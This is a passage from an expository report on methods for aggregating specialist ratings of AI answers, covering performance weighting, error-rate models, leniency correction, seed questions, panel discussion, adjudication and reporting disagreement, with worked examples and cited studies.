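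I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the fraction of the full range that interval *i* covers. On a range from 0 to 1,000, quantiles of 100, 400 and 700 score 0.24, while 350, 400 and 450 score 1.76. The organisers average this score over the questions. Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, so narrow ranges cannot make up for very poor statistical accuracy.

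An expert's weight, w, is C × I if C is at or above a cut-off, and zero otherwise. The organisers can set the cut-off at a fixed value, such as 0.05, or choose the one that gives the combined estimate the best score on the seed questions. The second option often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The cut-off discourages gaming because it means experts get their best expected score in the long run by stating what they really believe.

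Finally, the organisers average the experts' probability distributions using these weights:

f = Σ wₑfₑ / Σ wₑ

In this formula, fₑ is expert *e*'s distribution for a question, wₑ is that expert's weight, and f is the panel's combined distribution. If one expert has C = 0.68 and I = 1, and another has C = 0.10 and I = 2, the first receives 77% of the weight and the second receives 23%.

These weights can be unstable. In one study with 23 seed questions, Cooke removed each question in turn and recalculated the weights. One expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100%, and another's from zero to 59%. Ten seed questions, the usual number, can reveal only large differences between experts. Even so, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights usually beat equal weights on seed questions not used to calculate the weights.

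### Why it does not transfer directly to verdicts

The classical model cannot score true-or-false ratings because it needs quantiles, both to count how many true values fall in each interval and to measure the width of the range. Organisers could instead ask raters for the probability that each claim is false, but the model would still reward the wrong skill. If 3% of claims are false, a rater who gives every claim a 3% chance of being false is perfectly calibrated but has not identified any errors.

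One of Cooke's examples illustrates the difference. Two forecasters each predict the chance of rain on 1,000 days, spreading their forecasts evenly from 5% to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5% of the days with a 5% forecast, 15% of the days with a 15% forecast, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. Cooke regards the second forecaster as "massively inaccurate" because the stated probabilities are wrong. But if both had to say only "rain" or "no rain", the second would be right every day and the first on only 750 days.

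A panel that gives verdicts needs to know how often each rater is right, or what errors each tends to make. Three other methods use this kind of information.

### Weights from the odds of being right

The simplest method is a weighted vote. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyse a rule that gives each rater this weight:

w = ln[a / (1 − a)]

The letter *a* stands for the rater's accuracy, the share of claims they judge correctly. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. The organisers add up the weights on each side, and the larger total wins. No other rule is right more often if the organisers know each rater's accuracy, true and false claims are equally common, each rater is equally accurate on both, and the raters' errors are independent.

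Suppose three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. A simple majority is right when at least two of them are right:

- All three are right 32.4% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6).
- The best rater and exactly one of the others are right 43.2% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4).
- Only the two weaker raters are right 3.6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6).

The total is 79.2%, so the panel is less accurate than its best member. Under the log-odds rule, the best rater has a weight of 2.20 and the others have 0.41 each, so the two weaker raters can never outvote the best one, and the panel is right 90% of the time. Six raters with 60% accuracy would all have to agree to overrule the best one.

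The advantage disappears when the raters are closer in skill. If the two weaker raters were each right 80% of the time, their combined weight would be 2.77, enough to outvote the best rater. The weighted vote would then give the same verdicts as a simple majority, which would be right 92.8% of the time. Weighting may therefore not change the verdicts of a small panel of similarly able specialists.

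The assumed error rate of 50% is also far too high for current AI models. When errors are rare, many flags are wrong, as in the earlier example with 1,000 claims. The organisers can correct for this by adding a term to the vote that accounts for how common false claims are. A rater's overall accuracy can still be misleading, because if 3% of claims are false, a rater who marks everything true will be right 97% of the time.

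### How much a seed score shows

The organisers have to estimate each rater's accuracy from a limited number of seed questions. A rater who gets 18 out of 20 right has an observed accuracy of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The corresponding log-odds weights range from 0.84 to 3.5. If one rater is right 90% of the time and another 80%, the weaker rater has a one in four chance of doing at least as well on 20 seed questions.

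A perfect score is even more awkward, because the formula gives the rater an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich solve this by adding imaginary results to the real ones:

w = ln[(A + k) / (B + m − k)]

When a rater gets *k* of *m* seeds right, the organisers add A imaginary right answers and B imaginary wrong ones to that score. To shrink the weights towards equality, they can choose A and B so that A/(A + B) equals the panel's average accuracy. The table uses A = 16 and B = 4, for a panel that averages 80%.

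| Seeds right out of 20 | Log-odds weight | Shrunken weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Infinite | 2.20 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 1.73 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 14 | 0.85 | 1.10 |

The rater with 18 right answers now has 1.6 times the weight of the rater with 14, instead of 2.6 times. Stronger shrinkage may be appropriate, because these differences may not reflect skill at all. If every rater's true accuracy were 80%, chance alone would often produce scores between 14 and 18. The imaginary seeds matter less as the number of real seeds grows.

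Berend and Kontorovich tested several rules on simulated panels of five. The version with imaginary results did best at every number of test questions. The plain log-odds weights needed about 60 questions per expert to outperform a cruder rule based on how far each expert's score was above 50%. But the experts' true accuracies could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so a simple majority was right only half the time. Real specialists probably differ much less in accuracy, so weighting has less room to improve on a simple majority and shrinkage matters more.

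### Estimating error rates without known answers

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a method that doesn't require seed questions. They wanted to combine patient records that contained mistakes when nobody knew the correct entries. Their model estimates each rater's error rate separately for each kind of item, so it can distinguish a rater who misses false claims from one who flags true ones.

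For true-or-false verdicts, each rater *j* has a hit rate, hⱼ, the share of false claims they flag, and a false-alarm rate, fⱼ, the share of true claims they flag. If π is the share of all claims that are false, the odds that a particular claim is false start at π / (1 − π). The model multiplies these odds by hⱼ / fⱼ for each rater who flagged the claim and by (1 − hⱼ) / (1 − fⱼ) for each rater who passed it.

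Suppose 3% of claims are false. Rater A catches 95% of them and flags 1% of the true claims, while rater B catches 70% and flags 5%. If both flag a claim, it has a 98% chance of being false. The chance is 48% if only A flags it and 2% if only B does. A simple vote would treat both of these last two cases as ties.

The model can also overturn a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. Two of three raters put an item in a category that contains only 20% of items. Those two raters wrongly choose this category for 40% and 30% of the items that belong elsewhere. The third rater, who is more accurate, disagrees, and the model gives the majority's choice only an 11% chance of being right.

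When the correct answers aren't known, a computer has to estimate the raters' error rates and the truth of each claim together. It can start by provisionally treating the majority verdict on each claim as correct and calculating each rater's error rates from those verdicts. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability that each claim is false, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

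The method assumes that every claim has a true answer, that all false claims are equally hard to recognize as false, and that all true claims are equally easy to recognize as true. It also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer and that most raters do better than chance. On the 1975 panel in the ulcer example, a specialist who believed that bacteria could cause ulcers would have looked like a poor rater because everyone else disagreed. The method would then have given less weight to the only correct verdict.

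The estimates can also be unreliable when data are scarce. Passonneau and Carpenter had up to 25 labels for each item, far more than most panels that rate AI answers can collect. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the standard calculation often gives implausible error rates of exactly zero or one. Their software adds the equivalent of eight imaginary ratings for each rater and category, 60% of them correct. It also offers a version that pools information across raters, which moves each rater's estimates towards the panel average.

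Organisers who have seed questions can enter the known answers into the model, which makes it less dependent on the majority. Seeds also let them correct the headline score. In the 1,000-claim example, each rater flagged 5.3% of claims although only 3% were false. The correction is:

true error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the corrected error rate is 2.3 / 77, or 3%. If the organisers mistakenly estimated the false-alarm rate at 4%, they would report an error rate of 1.7%, so the correction is useful only when they have measured the false-alarm rate precisely.

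### Correcting for leniency

Some panels rate the accuracy of whole answers on a scale, for example from 1 to 5. A many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, can adjust these ratings for differences in leniency. "Facets" are the things that influence a rating, such as the answer, the criterion and the rater. The basic model is:

ln(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that rater *j* gives answer *n* a score of *k* rather than *k* − 1 on criterion *i*. On the right, θₙ is the answer's quality, δᵢ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, ρⱼ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching score *k* from *k* − 1. If a rater has a 73% chance of choosing 5 over 4 for some answer, a rater who is one unit more severe has a 50% chance. The model estimates all these quantities together, so an answer's estimated quality is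 not lower just because strict raters scored it.

This adjustment can change which AI model appears best. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed 15 raters' scores for news summaries on factual accuracy and three other criteria. Among the AI systems, a model called T5 had the highest average score, but two models trained on human feedback overtook it after the adjustment. One of them had received many of its ratings from a severe rater who also favoured the middle of the scale.

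However, nobody knows whether the new ranking is closer to the truth, because the study had no independent measure of quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each system, so the adjusted scores may not share a common scale. They describe their results as a proof of concept.

The method needs overlap between raters. If one group rates only the first 100 answers and another rates only the next 100, the model cannot distinguish a stricter second group from a worse second set of answers. The ratings should also reflect a single underlying quality, and be independent of one another once the model has accounted for that quality and the raters' severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that common versions also assume a rater is equally severe towards everything they rate, regardless of order. A doctor who is strict about drug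 doses but relaxed about dietary advice would break this assumption, as would one who becomes more lenient when tired.

A Rasch model can adjust for the lenient ClinicalBench reviewer, but it does not show whether the strict raters or the lenient ones are right, so the organisers still have to decide where the threshold should be.

The model can also show that a scale is badly designed. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to hate speech ratings from nine AI models. On a question about violence, the AI models agreed well (an alpha of 0.76), but the thresholds between the five response options were out of order, which suggests that the options did not represent successive degrees of violence. Merging options can fix this.

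### When raters make the same mistakes

Raters who trained together, or who consult the same website, may share mistakes, which is a serious problem for all three methods. Suppose rater A is right 80% of the time, while B and C are each right 75% of the time. If their errors were independent, the log-odds rule would be right 86% of the time. But if B and C always give the same verdict, they will outvote A whenever A disagrees with them, and the panel will be right only 75% of the time. Testing each rater separately on seed questions would not reveal the shared errors, but comparing the raters' errors on the same seeds would.

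Dawid and Skene's model can make matters worse, since it treats the agreement between B and C as evidence that both are accurate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine AI judges overlapped so much that the judges were worth about two independent votes. On one of four test sets, Dawid and Skene's model was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. On another, it raised accuracy slightly, from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their tested accuracy made almost no difference on any of the four.

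Some newer models estimate the dependence between raters. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI raters, two of them closely related, in which assuming independence leads to the wrong verdict even though each rater's error rates are known exactly. But estimating this dependence requires more data than a small panel is likely to have. It is easier to recruit raters with different training and have them work separately.

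### Building seed questions for AI answers

Seed questions should come from the raters' own field. Early research on the classical model found that experts' scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance on professional ones. A rater may also need a different weight in each field, which would require separate seed questions for each.

Organisers can make seeds by planting errors in claims they have already verified. They might change a drug dose, swap two dates or replace "most restrictions" with "all restrictions". *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) used a similar approach to test automated graders, adding progressively more factual errors to answers and checking whether the scores fell. A human panel also needs unaltered claims, or raters could get a perfect score by flagging everything. Someone who did not write the changes should confirm that each altered claim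 is false.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than the errors AI models make naturally. The organisers can reduce this problem by including real AI errors that a thorough investigation has confirmed. These real errors take a lot of work to collect, but they match the panel's actual task most closely.

Another source of seeds is facts that become available later, such as the result of a clinical trial or an official statistic due next month. Raters cannot look these up, so they are useful for testing judgement under uncertainty, but they also partly test forecasting. A rater who correctly says that today's evidence does not support a claim may look wrong next month because of an unlikely result. For a panel that judges claims by the evidence available when the model answered, later facts make good seeds only if the earlier evidence already pointed clearly to the answer.

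The seeds should match the ordinary claims in subject, length and difficulty. Seeds that everyone gets right can't be used to tell which experts are better. If the organisers choose only claims that experts already agree on, the set will probably be too easy. They can instead draw claims at random from real answers, investigate them thoroughly, and then add planted errors of similar difficulty.

The proportion of false claims is harder to match. At a natural rate of 3%, 100 seeds would contain only about three errors, so the organisers need to add false claims, as NewsBench did, and calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates separately. They also need many true claims, because a rater who wrongly flags 3 of 100 true seeds could have a real false-alarm rate anywhere from 1% to 8%. The added errors may make raters more suspicious than usual, so it helps to spread the seeds thinly among ordinary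 claims.

Raters should not know which claims are seeds, because they might check those claims more carefully. Secrecy also matters after the study if the organisers plan to reuse the seeds. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual practice in secure testing as publishing the test's design and the evidence for its validity, but not the live questions or answer keys. A panel could do the same and release seeds once it has retired them. Spreading seeds throughout the study also helps detect raters who become stricter or more lenient over time.

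The organisers should fix the weighting formula before they see how it affects the AI models' scores. Otherwise, they could try several cut-offs or degrees of shrinkage and choose the one that produces the result they prefer.

Seed questions are hardest to build for the claims that divide specialists most. If the evidence on a new treatment is unsettled, nobody can supply the correct verdict in advance. Weighting the panel by seed scores for such a claim means assuming that raters who are good at spotting wrong doses and dates are also better at weighing incomplete evidence. The panel's reasons for disagreeing may be more informative than its seed scores in these cases.

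## The case for discussion and a second round of rating

Even a specialist who scored well on the seed questions may misjudge a claim about a treatment if they haven't read its key trial. A colleague who has read the trial could quickly correct the mistake. Supporters of discussion therefore want panel members to rate each claim privately, exchange evidence and then rate it again. In the ulcer example, the rater who misremembered the year of the Nobel Prize would probably change the verdict once a colleague produced a source.

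Dalkey (1969), reporting early experiments at the RAND Corporation in *The Delphi Method*, pointed out that a group has at least as much relevant information as any one member, but also at least as much misinformation. Whether the second verdicts are better than the first depends on which of the two spreads. Researchers have designed several procedures to help the information spread instead of the misinformation.

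### Four procedures

Delphi, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. They answer a questionnaire, and the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers without names. In Dalkey's experiments, the summary gave the median and quartiles, so people could see whether their answers were in the middle half. The experts then answer again, sometimes over several rounds, and the median of the last round becomes the group's answer whether or not they all accept it. Some organisers share more. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* lists graphs, each person's earlier rating, and written comments, which sometimes come only from people with unusually high or low ratings.

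IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) used it to judge published findings in social science. Participants first studied a finding alone for about 15 minutes. They estimated the probability that a repeat of the study would succeed, with a lower and an upper bound, and could write down their reasons. Each group then saw its members' estimates and reasons without names and discussed them face to face with a facilitator for about 15 minutes. Everyone then gave a second private estimate, and the researchers averaged these. IDEA usually gives every expert equal weight, but in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) added weights based on each expert's performance.

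In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first write down their own estimates of an uncertain number, such as the share of a model's claims that are false. A facilitator turns each expert's estimates into a probability curve and shows the curves to the group, and the experts explain their differences. They then agree as a group on one curve to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The experts can keep their own views, but they have to settle on this curve in front of one another. This process takes too long for thousands of separate verdicts, so SHELF is better suited to a few important quantities.

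The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method was designed to decide when a medical treatment is worth giving. A panel, often of nine clinicians, receives a review of the evidence. Each member then privately rates the treatment for many types of patient, on a scale from 1 (the harms clearly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits clearly outweigh the harms). At a meeting, each member sees their own ratings beside the anonymous ratings of the others. A moderator leads a discussion, and the members then rate everything again in private.

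A median rating of 7 to 9 gives a result of "appropriate", 4 to 6 "uncertain" and 1 to 3 "inappropriate". But if at least three of the nine members choose 1 to 3 and at least three choose 7 to 9, the panel disagrees, and the result is "uncertain" whatever the median. A panel could use the same rule for AI answers, with 1 for "certainly false" and 9 for "certainly true". Ratings of 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 have a median of 7, which would normally count as true, but the claim would be uncertain under this rule.

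### Whether the second ratings are more accurate

The study by Wintle and colleagues is a useful test because the task resembled judging a claim and the researchers knew the answers. Five groups of five people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, assessed 25 findings that other teams had already tried to replicate. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failure). First-round scores ranged from about 0.13 to 0.25, and the average score fell by 0.03 after discussion. Of the 625 individual estimates, 254 moved closer to the truth, 121 moved further away and 250 stayed the same.

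About a third of the changes were in the wrong direction. The estimates that improved moved by only 13 percentage points on average, and a shift changes a true-or-false verdict only if the estimate crosses 50%. So a panel that records verdicts could gain less from discussion than these scores suggest.

Discussion may also help individuals more than the panel's combined answer. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) asked people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish. The researchers could later check predictions for 13 of them against real data. Of the 44 people who revised their best estimates, 36 became more accurate. Six of the eight groups also improved, but the median group error fell only from 0.031 to 0.027, on a scale where the largest possible error for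 a question was 0.31. Averaging had probably already cancelled some of the individual errors. Few people changed their answer to any one question, which also limited the effect on the groups.

Some of the corrections were simple. One participant had predicted 60 starfish per survey tow, noticed the mistake during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6 (the true figure was 0.14). Hemming and colleagues attribute most of the very large improvements on this question to clearing up ambiguous wording. A better rubric might have prevented some of these errors, but discussion allowed participants to correct them after the first ratings.

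Neither study had a comparison group that rated again without seeing anyone else's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,941 clinicians, who assessed a patient's risk and chose a treatment in cases with an accepted answer. Everyone answered three times, but only a randomly chosen group saw the average risk estimate of four anonymous colleagues between rounds.

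| | Revised alone | Saw colleagues' average |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy of risk estimates | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Gain in share choosing the correct treatment | 4.3 points | 7.3 points |

Clinicians working alone also improved, by half as much in their risk estimates and by more than half as much in their treatment choices. Seeing the colleagues' average helped mainly those whose first estimates had been least accurate. The clinicians never exchanged reasons, so this is good evidence for sharing a summary of the ratings but provides little evidence about discussion. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites an experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which sharing either statistics or arguments improved accuracy compared with sharing nothing.

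Dalkey compared anonymous feedback with conversation more directly. In one experiment, two groups of five graduate students answered 20 almanac-style questions. Each group discussed half of the questions face to face and answered the other half through repeated questionnaires. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's consensus was more accurate on seven, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, 23 people first received anonymous feedback, which made the group median more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. They then talked in groups of two or three, after which the median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight.

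These results are discouraging for face-to-face discussion, but the students were estimating figures such as the number of telephones in Africa. They could not look anything up, so they had little evidence to show one another, whereas specialists checking a drug dose can cite a guideline or a trial. An organiser could test whether discussion helps when raters have such evidence by giving two panels the same seed questions, then letting one panel discuss its verdicts and asking members of the other to recheck theirs alone.

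### When agreement grows for the wrong reasons

Discussion nearly always brings ratings closer together. In *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts judged how farming and other land uses affect African wildlife. After discussion, their scores became less spread out for 85% of the estimates for land vertebrates and 88% of those for plants. The discussion was meant to clarify the questions and share evidence, and it didn't require consensus. The narrower spread may therefore be a real improvement, but the spread would also have narrowed if the experts had moved towards the same wrong answer.

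Agreement is some evidence of accuracy. When Dalkey grouped questions by how widely the answers varied, the average error was larger in the groups with more variation. But for individual questions, the correlation between spread and error was only 0.26, so a narrow spread was weak evidence that a particular answer was right.

*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reviews several ways discussion can fail. Groups may follow their most dominant or dogmatic members instead of the best informed, or put cohesion ahead of accuracy (groupthink). Members also tend to talk about information they already share and leave out what only they know. This last tendency is a particular problem for supporters of discussion, whose main argument is that it brings out evidence only some raters have.

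Bolger and colleagues also tested how people respond to a majority. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about upcoming events, then showed them other people's answers and reasons. Two-thirds of these answers always opposed the participant's own, even when the participant was right. Group size, which ranged from seven to 19, affected how often people switched answers but not whether switching made them more accurate overall. A panel member's change of mind therefore does not by itself show that the discussion improved accuracy.

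Errors that panelists share are harder to deal with than a domineering colleague. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that in a Delphi-style experiment, groups' final accuracy depended strongly on whether a question was "tricky", meaning that people were likely to answer it confidently but wrongly. On the 1975 ulcer panel, discussion might well have persuaded a lone supporter of the bacterial explanation to abandon the only correct verdict.

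### Safeguards

The first safeguard is to collect each rater's verdict privately before the discussion starts. Raters then have to check the claim themselves, and the first person to speak cannot influence everyone's starting point. The organisers can also see who changed their mind and in which direction.

*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA for rare disease trialists* recommends removing names from the displayed estimates to reduce the influence of seniority and reputation. But anonymity is incomplete if the experts then defend their estimates in the same room. A written exchange preserves it better, though the *Networked crowds* experiment found substantial social influence even when people were anonymous and saw very little information about others.

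Raters should see written reasons as well as the vote count. For factual claims, a useful reason names a source and identifies the passage that supports or contradicts the claim. The organisers could share the reasons before the vote count, so that raters consider the evidence before they know which side is larger.

Panel organizers should also avoid pooling the feedback from very different specialists. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing the outcomes that clinical trials should measure, warns that a combined summary hides differences between groups such as patients and health professionals. On a panel rating AI answers, 70% of raters might accept a claim about a drug while all the pharmacologists reject it, and a combined summary would show only the 70%.

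Finally, raters should give their last verdict in private and be free to keep their original one. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS process* explains that IDEA combines the final estimates mathematically to limit groupthink, so nobody has to endorse a group answer. SHELF lacks this protection when the group agrees on its final curve, but the experts' joint judgement takes account of their arguments, which a formula cannot do.

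### Sending disagreements to a third rater

Adjudication by a third rater usually takes less time than discussion. In the invented example with 1,000 claims, the two raters split on 66. If an equally skilled third rater judged only those claims, without seeing the earlier verdicts, and the majority decided, the panel would flag about 29 claims, 27 of them false. Each original rater flagged 53 claims, only 24 of them false. Discussing the 66 claims for 15 minutes each would take every participant more than 16 hours.

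This calculation assumes that the third rater's errors are independent of the others'. The benefit would be smaller if all three relied on the same outdated textbook, or if the third rater deferred to a more senior colleague. An adjudicator should therefore record an independent verdict before reading anyone's reasons.

Two studies from 2026 show how much adjudication rules can differ. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave six AI models 30 patient cases in English and Polish. Two physicians used a rubric to score each of the 360 responses out of 24. They gave different scores to 125 responses, but only the 18 with the largest gaps (5% of all responses) went to a third physician, whose score replaced the average of the first two. The other 107 kept the average.

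The ICC for a single rater was 0.972 before adjudication, even though the physicians differed on more than a third of the responses. Most of their gaps were only one or two points, while the models differed much more, with GPT-5 averaging about 19 points and Bielik, a Polish model, about 11. Adjudication also could not have changed the overall average much. The 18 adjudicated responses had gaps of three to eight points, so a third score between the first two would move a response by at most four points. Even if all 18 had moved that far in the same direction, the average over the 360 responses would have changed by only 0.2.

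However, a rule based on the largest 5% of gaps is hard to transfer to other studies. A careless pair of raters would have about as many responses adjudicated as a careful pair and would leave much larger gaps unresolved. A fixed limit, such as any gap of at least three points, would send more responses to the third rater when the first two disagreed more.

*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) used a different rule for the physician comparison in its MedEvalArena test. Five physicians answered multiple-choice medical questions written by AI models, with two physicians answering each of 60 questions and one answering each of another 30. When a pair disagreed, a third physician answered the question without seeing their responses, and the majority determined whether the physicians' result counted as correct. The pairs agreed on 41 of the 60 questions,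 and a third physician settled the other 19.

After adjudication, the physicians were correct on 55 of the 60 questions (91.7%). Since one physician in each of the 19 split pairs was right, the totals imply that individual physicians were right between 76% and 84% of the time on the same questions. The third answer therefore seems to have helped. However, up to five of the questions may have been answered wrongly because both physicians made a mistake, and those never reached a third physician. Questions answered by only one person had a lower accuracy, 22 of 30 (73.3%), but comparing this with the 91.7% is unreliable because the two sets contained different questions.

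Neither study shows whether adjudication makes ratings of AI answers more accurate. In the study of English and Polish cases, the physicians rated AI answers, but the researchers had no independent set of correct scores to check the third physician against. In MedEvalArena, the physicians took a test instead of rating AI answers, and their answers counted as correct if they matched a key that an AI model had written and a panel of AI models had approved. Physicians questioned 17 of the 90 items, and another physician, who had access to the AI search tool OpenEvidence, upheld the key for all 17.

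The choice between discussion and adjudication also depends on the cause of the disagreement. If one rater has overlooked a source, either method may correct the mistake, but with discussion the rater also learns what went wrong. If the raters disagree about how strictly to apply the rubric, a third vote settles the claim but adds another rater's personal standard. A discussion, or just the raters' written reasons, can reveal the missing rule, which the organisers can then apply to every similar claim. If the panel re-examines only the claims on which the raters differ, neither method will catch an error that both raters share. The organisers could estimate how many such errors remain by having a random sample of agreed verdicts checked again.

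### Why the first ratings matter for reliability

Once raters have talked, their final verdicts are no longer independent evidence of what other specialists would say. Suppose 60% of all qualified specialists would initially mark a contested claim false, so that two chosen at random would agree 52% of the time. Now suppose five specialists chosen at random form a panel, and after a discussion they all adopt the panel's initial majority view. Agreement within the panel is then 100%, but two such panels would reach the same verdict only 57% of the time, because some panels would start with a majority who did not mark the claim false.

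An alpha calculated from the final verdicts, after the experts have discussed their ratings, would make the panel look far more reproducible than it is. Organisers should calculate inter-rater reliability from the private first-round ratings and report any later increase in agreement as an effect of the discussion. To measure the reliability of the final result, they need several panels that have not communicated with one another.

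The same problem affects other statistics. An analysis that treats 25 people in five discussion groups as 25 independent raters will usually produce confidence intervals that are too narrow. Centola and colleagues treated each network of 40 clinicians as one observation because its members had influenced one another. Wintle and colleagues allowed for similarities among people in the same group.

The first ratings are also needed to tell whether a panel converged because its members changed their minds or because dissenters stopped taking part. In the Great Barrier Reef study, 76 people completed the first round and 58 completed the second. Hemming and colleagues checked the first answers of the 18 who left and found that they had performed similarly to those who stayed.

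## The case for reporting disagreement instead of removing it

Stricter rules, performance weights, discussion and adjudication all turn several verdicts into one. Some researchers think this throws away useful information, and they want panels to publish how the verdicts split. If three of five specialists accept a claim and two reject it, a reader who sees only "true" cannot tell that claim from one that all five accept.

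Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made an early case for this view. They asked people to read medical sentences and say how two terms in each were related. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, which doctors inject to make MRI scans clearer, to a rare disease in patients with kidney failure. Some readers thought the sentence described a cause, others a side effect. By definition, a cause was always sufficient to produce the disease, while a side effect was only a possible result of a drug, but most experts could not tell which the sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement is "not noise but signal", because it shows which sentences are vague. They also warned that very detailed guidelines can raise agreement by forcing raters into choices they don't believe in.

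Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the different views can't all hold. Plank treats slips of attention as errors and accepts that some questions, such as what the capital of Italy is, have a single answer.

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) extend the argument to medicine in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. They distinguish weak perspectivism, in which organisers collect many verdicts but combine them into one, from strong perspectivism, in which organisers keep every verdict through to the final evaluation. They cite a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images and none agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time. They take this to mean that the majority verdict represented few of the radiologists well. But the same pattern would appear if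 each radiologist made occasional independent mistakes and the majority was usually right.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives a better example of legitimate disagreement. To diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, specialists check whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of the cells in a patient's bone marrow. Plasma cells range gradually from normal to highly abnormal, and specialists differ over which borderline cells to count, so two of them could put the same patient on opposite sides of the threshold. Gitau argues that neither is simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a standard that their profession has never fully written down.

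### Three psychiatrists and 360 AI responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) give detailed evidence in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that specialists can apply different standards to AI answers. They wrote messages from imaginary users with symptoms of conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute training session, then independently rated all 360 responses on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written each response.

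| Factor | ICC, single rater | Alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
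| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Reliability was poor on every factor. Even the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings had an ICC of 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the factor.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Ratings of responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts deviated by an average of 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for responses about ADHD. The average was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, but seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm.

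The researchers then interviewed the psychiatrists and found three different approaches. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive people away. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know.

These approaches help explain the negative alpha for the boundaries factor, which covered how clearly a response stated the AI's limits. Rater C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. As a result, C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. Alpha falls below zero when raters differ this consistently in leniency, even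 if they don't rank the responses in opposite orders.

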